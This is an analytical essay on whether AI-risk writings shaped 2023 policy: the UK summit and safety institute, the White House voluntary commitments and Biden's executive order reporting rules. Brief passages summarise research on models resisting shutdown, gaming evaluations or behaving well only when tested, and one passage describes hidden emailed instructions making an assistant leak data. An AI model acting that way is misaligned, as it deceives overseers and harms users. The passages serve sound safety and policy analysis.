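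The reference to the experts' warning is weak evidence that the warning helped to cause the summit. A famous warning from the week before makes a good introduction to any AI announcement, so the press office might have mentioned it anyway. Suppose the chance of a mention was 90% if the warning had helped to cause the summit and 60% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a starting probability of 25% to about 33%.

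Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote on the day of the announcement that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) later described policymakers that June as "in a state of panic", with the one-sentence letter fresh in their minds. Both accounts fit the sequence of events, but they would fit it equally well if ChatGPT, Hinton's departure from Google and the talks in Downing Street had caused most of the alarm.

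Better evidence that Sunak had taken in the statement came on 12 June, when he opened London Tech Week beside Hassabis. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, an interviewer asked whether he believed in an existential risk. Sunak talked first about jobs and misuse, then about dangers that some people would call existential and others would put "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war". This is almost word for word the statement's comparison, which shows that he remembered the text, though he was careful not to say he agreed with it.

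### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit

The best evidence for the statement's influence is a speech that Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He quoted the statement in full. He then said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act", and that he was acting in three ways. The first was to set up an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme dangers. The second was the summit, by then a week away. (The third was to make sure that the country benefited from AI.)

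This resembles Roosevelt's reply to Einstein, but Roosevelt was writing to one man within days, while Sunak was addressing the public five months later. Sunak had to justify spending money on a danger that he called unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over. A statement signed by famous scientists was useful for that, whether or not it had changed his mind.

He also gave reasons for the institute that don't depend on the statement. Only the companies were testing their own models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He said only governments could properly assess threats to national security. The institute was also largely the taskforce made permanent, and the taskforce was already funded and working on safety.

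At Bletchley Park, 29 signatories (28 countries and the European Union) agreed to keep working together on AI risks. Nine companies agreed to let government institutes test models before release, according to a TIME profile of Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who led the negotiations for Britain. The signatories' declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase quoted in the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. The phrase is too general to count as a match with the extinction-risk statement. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress "limited, but meaningful", and noted that few details of the companies' promise were available.

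There is moderate evidence that the statement influenced Britain's decisions on the summit and the institute. Sunak repeated its words and cited its signatories' warnings as a reason to act, but he had policies to promote, and three of the most important signatories had already spoken to him in person. If the statement had an effect, it probably strengthened or sped up plans that officials had begun to make. There is weak evidence that Britain would have had no summit or no institute without it.

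### Ian Hogarth's essay

In April 2023 the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's essay on the race towards "God-like AI", which he warned could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The essay spread widely. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister.

Hogarth was already known before he wrote the essay. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, founded the concert-listings company Songkick, and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* cites his business career, the annual report and his visiting professorship at University College London, but does not mention the essay. That omission is only weak evidence that the essay played no part in his appointment, because a government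 that wants to attract AI companies might prefer not to advertise that its new chair had warned against what they were building.

Neither the announcement nor TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile from that September, names a minister or official who had read the essay before the appointment. Someone in Downing Street very likely had, given how widely it circulated. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, introduced Hogarth as the essay's author and cited the essay as a sign that he was serious about existential risk. But the post's author had no link to the taskforce and could not say why the government had chosen Hogarth.

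Clifford, who helped design the taskforce that spring, personally knew the heads of the leading AI companies. Advisers with such contacts could have learned Hogarth's views from him directly, so those views may have recommended him even if he had not published the essay.

It is also hard to see the essay's influence in what the taskforce did. Hogarth wanted to slow the race, but the taskforce had no power to slow anyone. It began partly as a way to build Britain's own AI capability. The emphasis on safety grew after he arrived, but the joint statement of 24 May had already given the taskforce a role in safety nearly a month before his appointment. Once in the job, he told TIME that it would concentrate on near-term risks, such as AI tools that help people mount cyberattacks or design dangerous pathogens.

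The evidence that the essay got Hogarth the job or shaped the taskforce is weak. A memo on the shortlist, or an official's recollection of passing the essay around, could make the evidence for the first claim much stronger.

### Von der Leyen quotes the statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the statement its most prominent European audience when she read it out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*). She presented it as a warning from hundreds of developers, academics and experts, and added that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology responsibly.

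Her proposals had little to do with extinction. She asked legislators to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. She wanted a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the body that reviews climate science for governments. She also announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* singled out the supercomputers as the news in this part of the speech, and they were the only new measure in it. If she had just concluded that AI might cause human extinction, she would presumably have begun with different proposals.

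Three days earlier, von der Leyen had already called for a new global framework. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she said that even the makers of AI were "calling on political leaders to regulate". The extinction statement doesn't mention regulation, so she may have had other appeals in mind, such as Altman's testimony in Washington.

The quotation proves that the statement reached the head of the European Commission. The grade for the claim that it changed an EU decision is "none shown". Sunak also proposed an international panel modelled on the climate panel, but nothing in the statement suggests one, and the climate panel is an obvious model for anyone who wants governments to agree on the science.

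### Present harms and company interests

Critics thought the statement had the wrong kind of influence. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer agreed that the statement drew attention away from propaganda and bias. He pointed out that a risk can affect a whole society without threatening to kill everyone, as social media had shown.

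AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder form of the objection. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, accepts that long-term risks deserve consideration but objects to focusing only on human-level AI. It argues that the movements behind this focus receive disproportionate resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

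Hendrycks replied that regulators could also deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms", and the center's press release called it crucial to address them. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who signed, had more reason than most to fear that AI would draw public attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time.

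Critics who say the statement distracted governments from present harms are making a causal claim, which needs the same kind of evidence as the claims they dispute. They would have to find a measure against bias or disinformation that a government dropped or delayed because of the statement. In Britain the obvious candidate is Sunak's refusal to "rush to regulate", which suited the companies well, but the white paper had taken the same position in March, before the statement was published. Experimenters have since tested whether warnings of extinction reduce readers' concern about present harms, though a result about readers may not hold for a cabinet with limited time.

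The complaint about company interests has more support. After the companies promised Britain access to their models, officials asked for the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained neural network and are an AI company's most valuable asset. The companies refused, and according to TIME, officials privately conceded that they should never have asked. The officials settled for testing the models through a chat interface. Companies that had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority were still deciding how closely a government could inspect their models. They had a respectable reason for withholding the weights, since giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others.

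### The British commitments since Bletchley

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three of the most advanced ones before their release. Its £100 million in funding was about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It could find dangers but could not certify that a model was safe. It often did not disclose its results or whether the companies had acted on them, so outsiders had trouble judging whether the tests made any model safer.

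At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) recounts this and describes a sharp turn in British policy afterwards. Labour won power that summer after promising binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models. Six months later it had not put a bill before Parliament, and the companies' cooperation with the institute remained voluntary.

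In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the new name as a significant change of approach and noted that the government had just agreed to use Anthropic's technology in public services. *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) reports that Labour discarded much of what the Conservatives had left behind but still "poured resources" into the institute.

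The institute also kept its access to the most advanced models. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States able to examine it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week, the institute had published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

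## Did the frontier AI policy papers of 2023 shape the White House voluntary commitments?

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the heads of leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, the White House announced that seven American companies had made eight promises about how they would develop AI. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No law required the promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

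Two recent research papers had proposed several of the measures in the White House commitments. The papers were much more detailed than the extinction statement, so an investigator can compare them with the commitments item by item. But some of the people who wrote them worked for the companies that made the commitments, which makes the papers' influence harder to judge.

### Testing models for extreme risks

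The earlier paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), appeared in May. It recommended that developers test general-purpose models for the ability to cause disasters, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems, helping to build a weapon or spreading copies of itself. An alignment evaluation checks whether it would tend to use such abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. The paper recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused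 it or it pursued the wrong goals.

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that worrying test results should lead a developer to delay or pause training, limit a release, warn others or tighten security. They also warned against trusting the tests too much. A developer might train a model to pass them, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and a model that could tell it was being tested might behave well only during the test. The researchers suggested that governments require outside audits and prohibit the release of models that pose extreme risks.

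### Three problems for regulators

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went into more detail about what governments should do. It came out in early July and had 24 authors, seven of whom had also worked on the May paper. It defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and argued that such models posed three problems.

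The unexpected capabilities problem is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, people found that language models solved more problems when told to reason step by step.

The deployment safety problem is that safeguards can fail once a model is in use. An attacker might email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their messages, and the assistant might then leak private data. Developers also can't just remove harmful skills, because many skills have both good and bad uses. Persuasive writing, for example, helps both advertisers and propagandists.

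The proliferation problem is that models spread quickly. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If a model is found to be dangerous only after its weights have spread, its developer can't take it back. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules to cover the development of models as well as their use.

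"Frontier AI Regulation" described three building blocks for regulating frontier models. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write and update safety standards. To keep regulators informed, developers would register and report their work, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments would get companies to comply through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences, which a company would need before widely releasing a frontier model and perhaps before training one. The paper said licences were justified only for the riskiest work, and that imposing them on the models of 2023 might be excessive.

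The proposed standards had four main parts. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people could control it, bring in outside experts, base the release decision on the risk, and keep watching for new dangers after release. A chatbot that could answer school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

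### When the White House drafted the promises

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, before either paper came out. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. The July paper was public by 10 July, eleven days before the White House announced the commitments; three of its authors published a summary that day.

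Published accounts do not identify who drafted the commitments or when. The Associated Press (2023), in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree…*, wrote that the administration had "brokered" them, but did not name anyone who wrote the text. The White House consulted 20 other governments about the commitments before announcing them. It could hardly have done that, written the commitments and negotiated them with seven companies in the eleven days between the July paper and the announcement, so the drafting very probably began before the paper was published.

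A draft of the paper could still have played a part. Some of the authors had attended a workshop on it, so people at the companies knew the proposals before the public did. No record shows that the draft reached the White House. The May paper had more time to influence the commitments, but the government and the companies had also begun their talks before it was published.

### What the companies accepted

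The promises resemble the papers most closely on testing and security. They differ most on who decides whether a company may release a model.

| Subject | Proposals in the papers | Promises of 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Outside experts test models before release, with enough access and time to do it properly | Companies test models before release, partly with independent experts |
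| Security of weights | Strong protection against theft, including by employees | Companies invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders |
| Information sharing | Developers report worrying test results to one another and to regulators | Companies share good practice, and attempts to get round safeguards, with industry and governments |
| Public reporting | Developers consider publishing test results and risk assessments | Companies publish models' abilities, limits and suitable uses |
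| Release decisions | The assessed risk determines whether and how to release a model | No rule connects test results to a release |
| Registration and licensing | Developers register and report, and may need a licence | None |

The companies also promised to develop watermarks for AI-generated content, study bias and privacy, and use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, none of which were among the papers' main proposals. They agreed to help outsiders report flaws in released systems, a much weaker measure than the repeated risk assessments in the July paper.

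The most telling gap concerns release decisions. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how safety test results would affect a release, or how they would decide whether to make a model free to download. Meta had published the weights of some of its advanced models, while most of the other companies were more cautious. If the White House had insisted on a rule strict enough to meet the July paper's recommendations, at least one company would probably have refused to sign.

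The overlap between the papers and the commitments is weak evidence that the papers had an effect, because some companies were already doing what both described. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread on their own. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news article on the announcement, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the promises. The government also had its own worries about the theft of model weights, and Ee and O'Brien report that it had already briefed the laboratories on cybersecurity.

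The July paper contains several details arbitrary enough that finding them in the White House commitments would suggest borrowing. It proposes repeating a light risk assessment every three months, monitoring a model of uncertain risk for perhaps a year, and sorting models into four levels of risk. It also suggests a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. None of these details appears in the commitments, though Biden's executive order that autumn used the same 10^26 figure.

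The full text of the commitments is a slightly better match. Companies agreed to test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, hacking ability and "autonomous system control", and to share information about dangerous or emergent capabilities. The May paper covers many of the same topics. But officials had their own reasons to include hacking and biology. Tantum Collins, a former White House official, said in an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*) that many people in government had long worried about those dangers without thinking of AI. Concern about autonomous AI is less traditional, and may have come from the researchers who were already testing for it.

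### The same people on both sides

Collins was also an author of the July paper. According to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, he had worked at DeepMind and then on AI and national security in the White House science office. He was at Harvard by the time of the paper, and there is no evidence that he worked on the commitments.

Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the July paper. Two people from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind were among the six who set its direction. The authors also thanked Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had co-written the May paper, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Every company at the 4 May meeting therefore had someone who had written or commented on the July paper. The authors stated that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it.

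This overlap makes a common cause likely. If OpenAI's policy staff believed in outside testing, they could recommend it both in a paper and to the executives who were talking to the White House. The same promise would then have appeared even if nobody had published the paper.

Officials also knew people in this small field. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023 according to a podcast on Audioboom, had been a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to a Cipher Brief transcript. The July paper's acknowledgements include Helen Toner, who published on frontier AI with the same centre. The White House was also inviting written advice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank where two of the July authors worked, sent its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*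 (2023) on 20 July, a day before the announcement. The response recommended policies for frontier AI but came too late to have shaped the announcement.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit whose staff included the paper's lead author, described the paper's influence in its *Annual Report 2023*. It mentioned citations in testimony to Congress and in an international scientific report, but not the White House commitments. Two of the paper's authors later wrote in Lawfare that the commitments were part of a "growing global consensus", and did not take credit for them. GovAI depends on donors, so it had a strong reason to report such a success if it knew of one.

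Writing the paper could still have helped. Employees of rival companies had to discuss one draft and agree on wording they could sign, which may have made it easier for their employers to agree on the commitments two weeks later. An email from a negotiator who used the draft would be good evidence of this. The current evidence that either paper shaped the commitments is weak.

### How "frontier AI" caught on

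The case is stronger that the papers influenced the commitments' language. Anderljung and colleagues presented "frontier AI" as their own term, although Shevlane and colleagues had used "frontier AI systems" in May. The July commitments covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and the companies promised to support "frontier AI systems" that help solve society's problems. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

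Britain soon renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the companies' promises at the 2024 Seoul summit were called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In 2026 President Trump asked companies to give the government early access to "covered frontier models" for security checks, as described in CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*.

The word "frontier" spread without the July paper's definition. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the British government's definition, which covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can meet it without being dangerous. Some of the July authors had preferred a definition based on capability, because a regulator could apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was. Critics of the term include G. Helfrich, who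 published an article urging people to reject it.

There is moderate evidence that the papers helped spread the term "frontier". GovAI advised British officials and lent staff to the ministry responsible for AI, so it could pass the term on directly. But "frontier" is an ordinary word for the leading edge of a technology, and the companies whose staff wrote the papers could have popularised it without the papers.

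### Did companies write their own rules?

The Associated Press reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried the regulation under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller firms could not afford to comply. That objection applies to the licences in the July paper. The complaint about the voluntary promises was instead that they required too little. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges.

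Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that rules informed by industry experts might be biased towards industry. They argued for involving companies anyway because companies had much of the expertise. They added that standards for the newest models barely existed, and that developers could try out practices that governments might later make compulsory. To limit companies' influence, they suggested seeking detailed advice from universities and civil society before adopting any of the paper's proposals, and requiring a waiting period before regulators could work for the companies they had overseen.

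This is a reasonable case for consulting companies, but it depends on governments taking the later step. The authors thought self-regulation would not be enough. Paul Scharre, whom they thanked for comments, called the promises a "valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden also said new laws would be needed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. If the companies did shape the promises to suit themselves, the evidence is that the promises omit licences and release rules.

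### How far the companies kept their word

Eight more companies made the promises in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple came last at 13%.

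The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The study also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the list, and only those two had arranged to share non-public information with the government. The average for watermarking was 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

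A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. Some of the promises were also too vague to check, such as the one to protect children. In addition, the original seven signatories' promises applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a new model that equalled GPT-4 was exempt.

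A high score doesn't show that the promises changed anything either. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the promises already fitted the first group's business better. The White House set up no system for monitoring compliance, so nobody has a record of what the companies would otherwise have done. The promises outlasted Biden's executive order, which the next administration rescinded, but CNAS (2025) expects that voluntary sharing of information with the government won't be enough as companies come to have more to lose from openness.

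## Did any published text produce the reporting rules in Biden's 2023 executive order?

Under the voluntary commitments of July 2023, companies decided how much to tell the government about their models. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the Department of Commerce. He needed authority from Congress to require these reports, and he relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

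Six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on AI and biosecurity. One of them contained the same number as the order, 10^26. Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that the order included all six. But RAND staff had reportedly also been sending drafts to the White House in private, so the order could resemble the testimony even if nobody at the White House had read it.

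### What developers had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to report on three subjects:

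- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

Because a new model's abilities are hard to predict, the order also set thresholds based on computing power, to apply until Commerce wrote better ones. The rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). That was roughly five times the computation used for GPT-4, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised biology models need far less computation than chatbots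 and could still help someone design a pathogen.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. (The two units are easy to confuse. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the 10^26 figure as operations per second, but it is a total for the whole of training.)

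### Alstott's list and the order

Alstott (2023) set out his recommendations in a few numbered paragraphs in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. If the first four correspond to any part of the order, it is section 4.2. The last two correspond to section 4.4.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, and for foreign resellers to check identities |
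| Developers and hardware operators keep models secure during and after training, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report what security they have |
| Independent assessors check the same models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests |
| A "safe harbor" lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Section 4 contains no safe harbour |
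| Suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check who their customers are | A new framework encourages suppliers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from those who follow it |
| Suppliers screen genetic material above a threshold length, such as 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), for danger | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with no minimum length |

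Cruz's claim is too strong. Five of the six subjects appear in section 4 of the order, but in most cases the order did much less than Alstott wanted. The closest match is the duty to report large computing clusters, but the order did not require owners to secure them. Customer checks applied only to foreigners. The government pressured gene synthesis suppliers through its research budget, so a supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore the screening framework.

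Alstott's testimony and Biden's order differ most on independent assessment. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of the hearing, quotes him as saying that regulators "only approve launches that point away from people's houses". Under Biden's order, a company would have reported its model's risks to the government and then released the model without needing approval.

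These differences show that Cruz was wrong about what the order contained, but they are weak evidence against RAND's influence on it. When Senator Mitt Romney asked who should be in charge, Alstott answered that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system likely to get millions of people killed, and that Congress would have to create that authority. Biden could not create it by executive order, so even if Alstott had written section 4 himself, he would probably have had to settle for reporting requirements.

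Some of the similarities are also weak evidence that Alstott's testimony influenced the order, because other people wanted the same things. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified alongside Alstott and also recommended screening DNA sequences. He thought this was a higher priority than stopping chatbots from giving out biological information, which was already easy to find. The order directed officials to build on existing government guidance about gene synthesis.

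### Where 10^26 came from

The number, 10^26 operations, looks like a better clue. It had appeared in July 2023 in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* about how a law could identify risky models before they were trained. The appendix suggested that one simple approach was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 operations. It also raised the possibility of exempting all models below that threshold, which would have cost around $100 million or more to reach.

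The July paper did not firmly recommend 10^26 or any other definition. It warned that better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. It suggested that the threshold might fall over time to compensate.

RAND's public statements became more specific during the same year. In March its president, Jason Matheny, told the Senate that the government should consider tracking where AI hardware went and what people used it for. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), did not propose a compute threshold. In August he argued in the Washington Post for licensing large concentrations of chips, checking the customers of cloud companies and reviewing models before release. GlobeSt's report on the article, *A Roadmap for Regulating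 Generative AI* (2023), mentions no figure for computation either. Alstott used 10^26 in September, two months after the July paper.

He may have taken the figure from the paper, or from someone who had read it. He had worked in the White House science office, as had Tantum Collins, who co-wrote the paper. But the figure could also have come up in conversation among people thinking about the same problem, and the July paper could have been the first to publish it.

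The shared number is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because people who set such thresholds usually choose a power of ten. In 2023, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, which was already on the market, while 10^27 would have covered only models trained with at least about fifty times as much compute as GPT-4. For an official who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one, 10^26 was the obvious choice. Others had different goals, so the European Union set its threshold at 10^25 and some researchers have proposed 10^27.

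Suppose a drafter who had never seen the figure would have chosen 10^26 half the time, and one who was copying would always have chosen it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the match raises a 25% starting probability of copying to 40%. A match on a less round number, such as 3.7 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence.

The match also doesn't show how the figure reached the White House. It might have gone directly from the July paper, through Alstott's testimony, or in a private draft. Alstott left the figure out when he spoke, telling senators only that the threshold could be "several times larger than any AI system made today", so anyone who took it from his testimony must have read the written version.

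In his testimony, Alstott did not mention the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models or its criterion that a cluster's machines be connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The cluster sizes also differ. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly used for training, so 10,000 of them would reach about 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold. Someone with technical knowledge supplied these details from a source other than Alstott's published list.

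### RAND's private drafts

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). By his account, Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. Alstott held that title at RAND.

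Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Fox News has since reported that a spokesperson said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true, since Matheny's staff could have advised the White House without him. RAND and its critics seem to agree that RAND contributed something but disagree about how much.

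If RAND staff did send drafts to the White House, the drafts and Alstott's testimony both came from the views of RAND's staff. The White House would then have had the drafts even if Alstott had missed the hearing.

The dates support the same conclusion. When the White House announced the voluntary commitments in July, it said it was already developing an executive order. The final order assigned work to more than fifty federal agencies, and Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed it. His testimony therefore fails the hoop test as the origin of the order. It came early enough to have changed a threshold or a paragraph, but RAND's private advice could have done that too, perhaps sooner.

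Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order before it was published. Dated drafts of the order would be much better evidence than any comparison of the published texts. If the 10^26 threshold first appeared in a White House draft in August, Alstott's testimony could not have been its source. A first appearance in the last week of September, with a note citing his statement, would be strong evidence that the threshold came from the testimony.

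### Money, jobs and motives

RAND had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, a donor with strong views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. It gave another $10.5 million in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts. The second came the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting.

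Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But the accusation drew on real connections. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees the company. Tasha McCauley, who held an adjunct post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

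Records released in 2026 show another connection. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET while holding senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Matheny had founded CSET, and Open Philanthropy funded it almost entirely. To recruit Buchanan, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed Georgetown each month.

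Buchanan was Biden's special adviser on AI when the White House wrote the order. He and Matheny had worked together in two places, so RAND could have given him its ideas without a Senate hearing. But the records do not show who drafted the order, or that Buchanan took instructions from anyone outside government. He told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is a reasonable alternative to donors having bought the policy.

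None of the people describing RAND's role is disinterested. Cruz opposed the order and wrote his letter less than two months before a presidential election. His main theme was that Biden wanted to use AI regulation to control speech, although the tests covered by section 4.2 mostly concerned weapons, hacking and self-replication. The more RAND had written, the stronger his argument that a think tank with ties to AI companies was making federal policy. Once the story became a scandal, RAND had good reason to minimise its role, because it depends on government contracts and a reputation for being nonpartisan. Matheny's acknowledgement, if Cruz reports it correctly, is more useful because he made it before Politico's article, when a think tank might still have been proud of helping, though that also gave him a reason to exaggerate.

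### ChatGPT, the July promises and a film

The White House had other reasons to act besides RAND's advice. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and Biden had met the heads of the main laboratories in May. Other organisations were also sending advice. In July, CNAS urged the government to make good security a condition of federal contracts for AI and cloud companies, and asked Congress for a dedicated frontier AI regulator. The reporting rules in section 4.2 do neither, so they are closer to Alstott's list than to CNAS's proposals.

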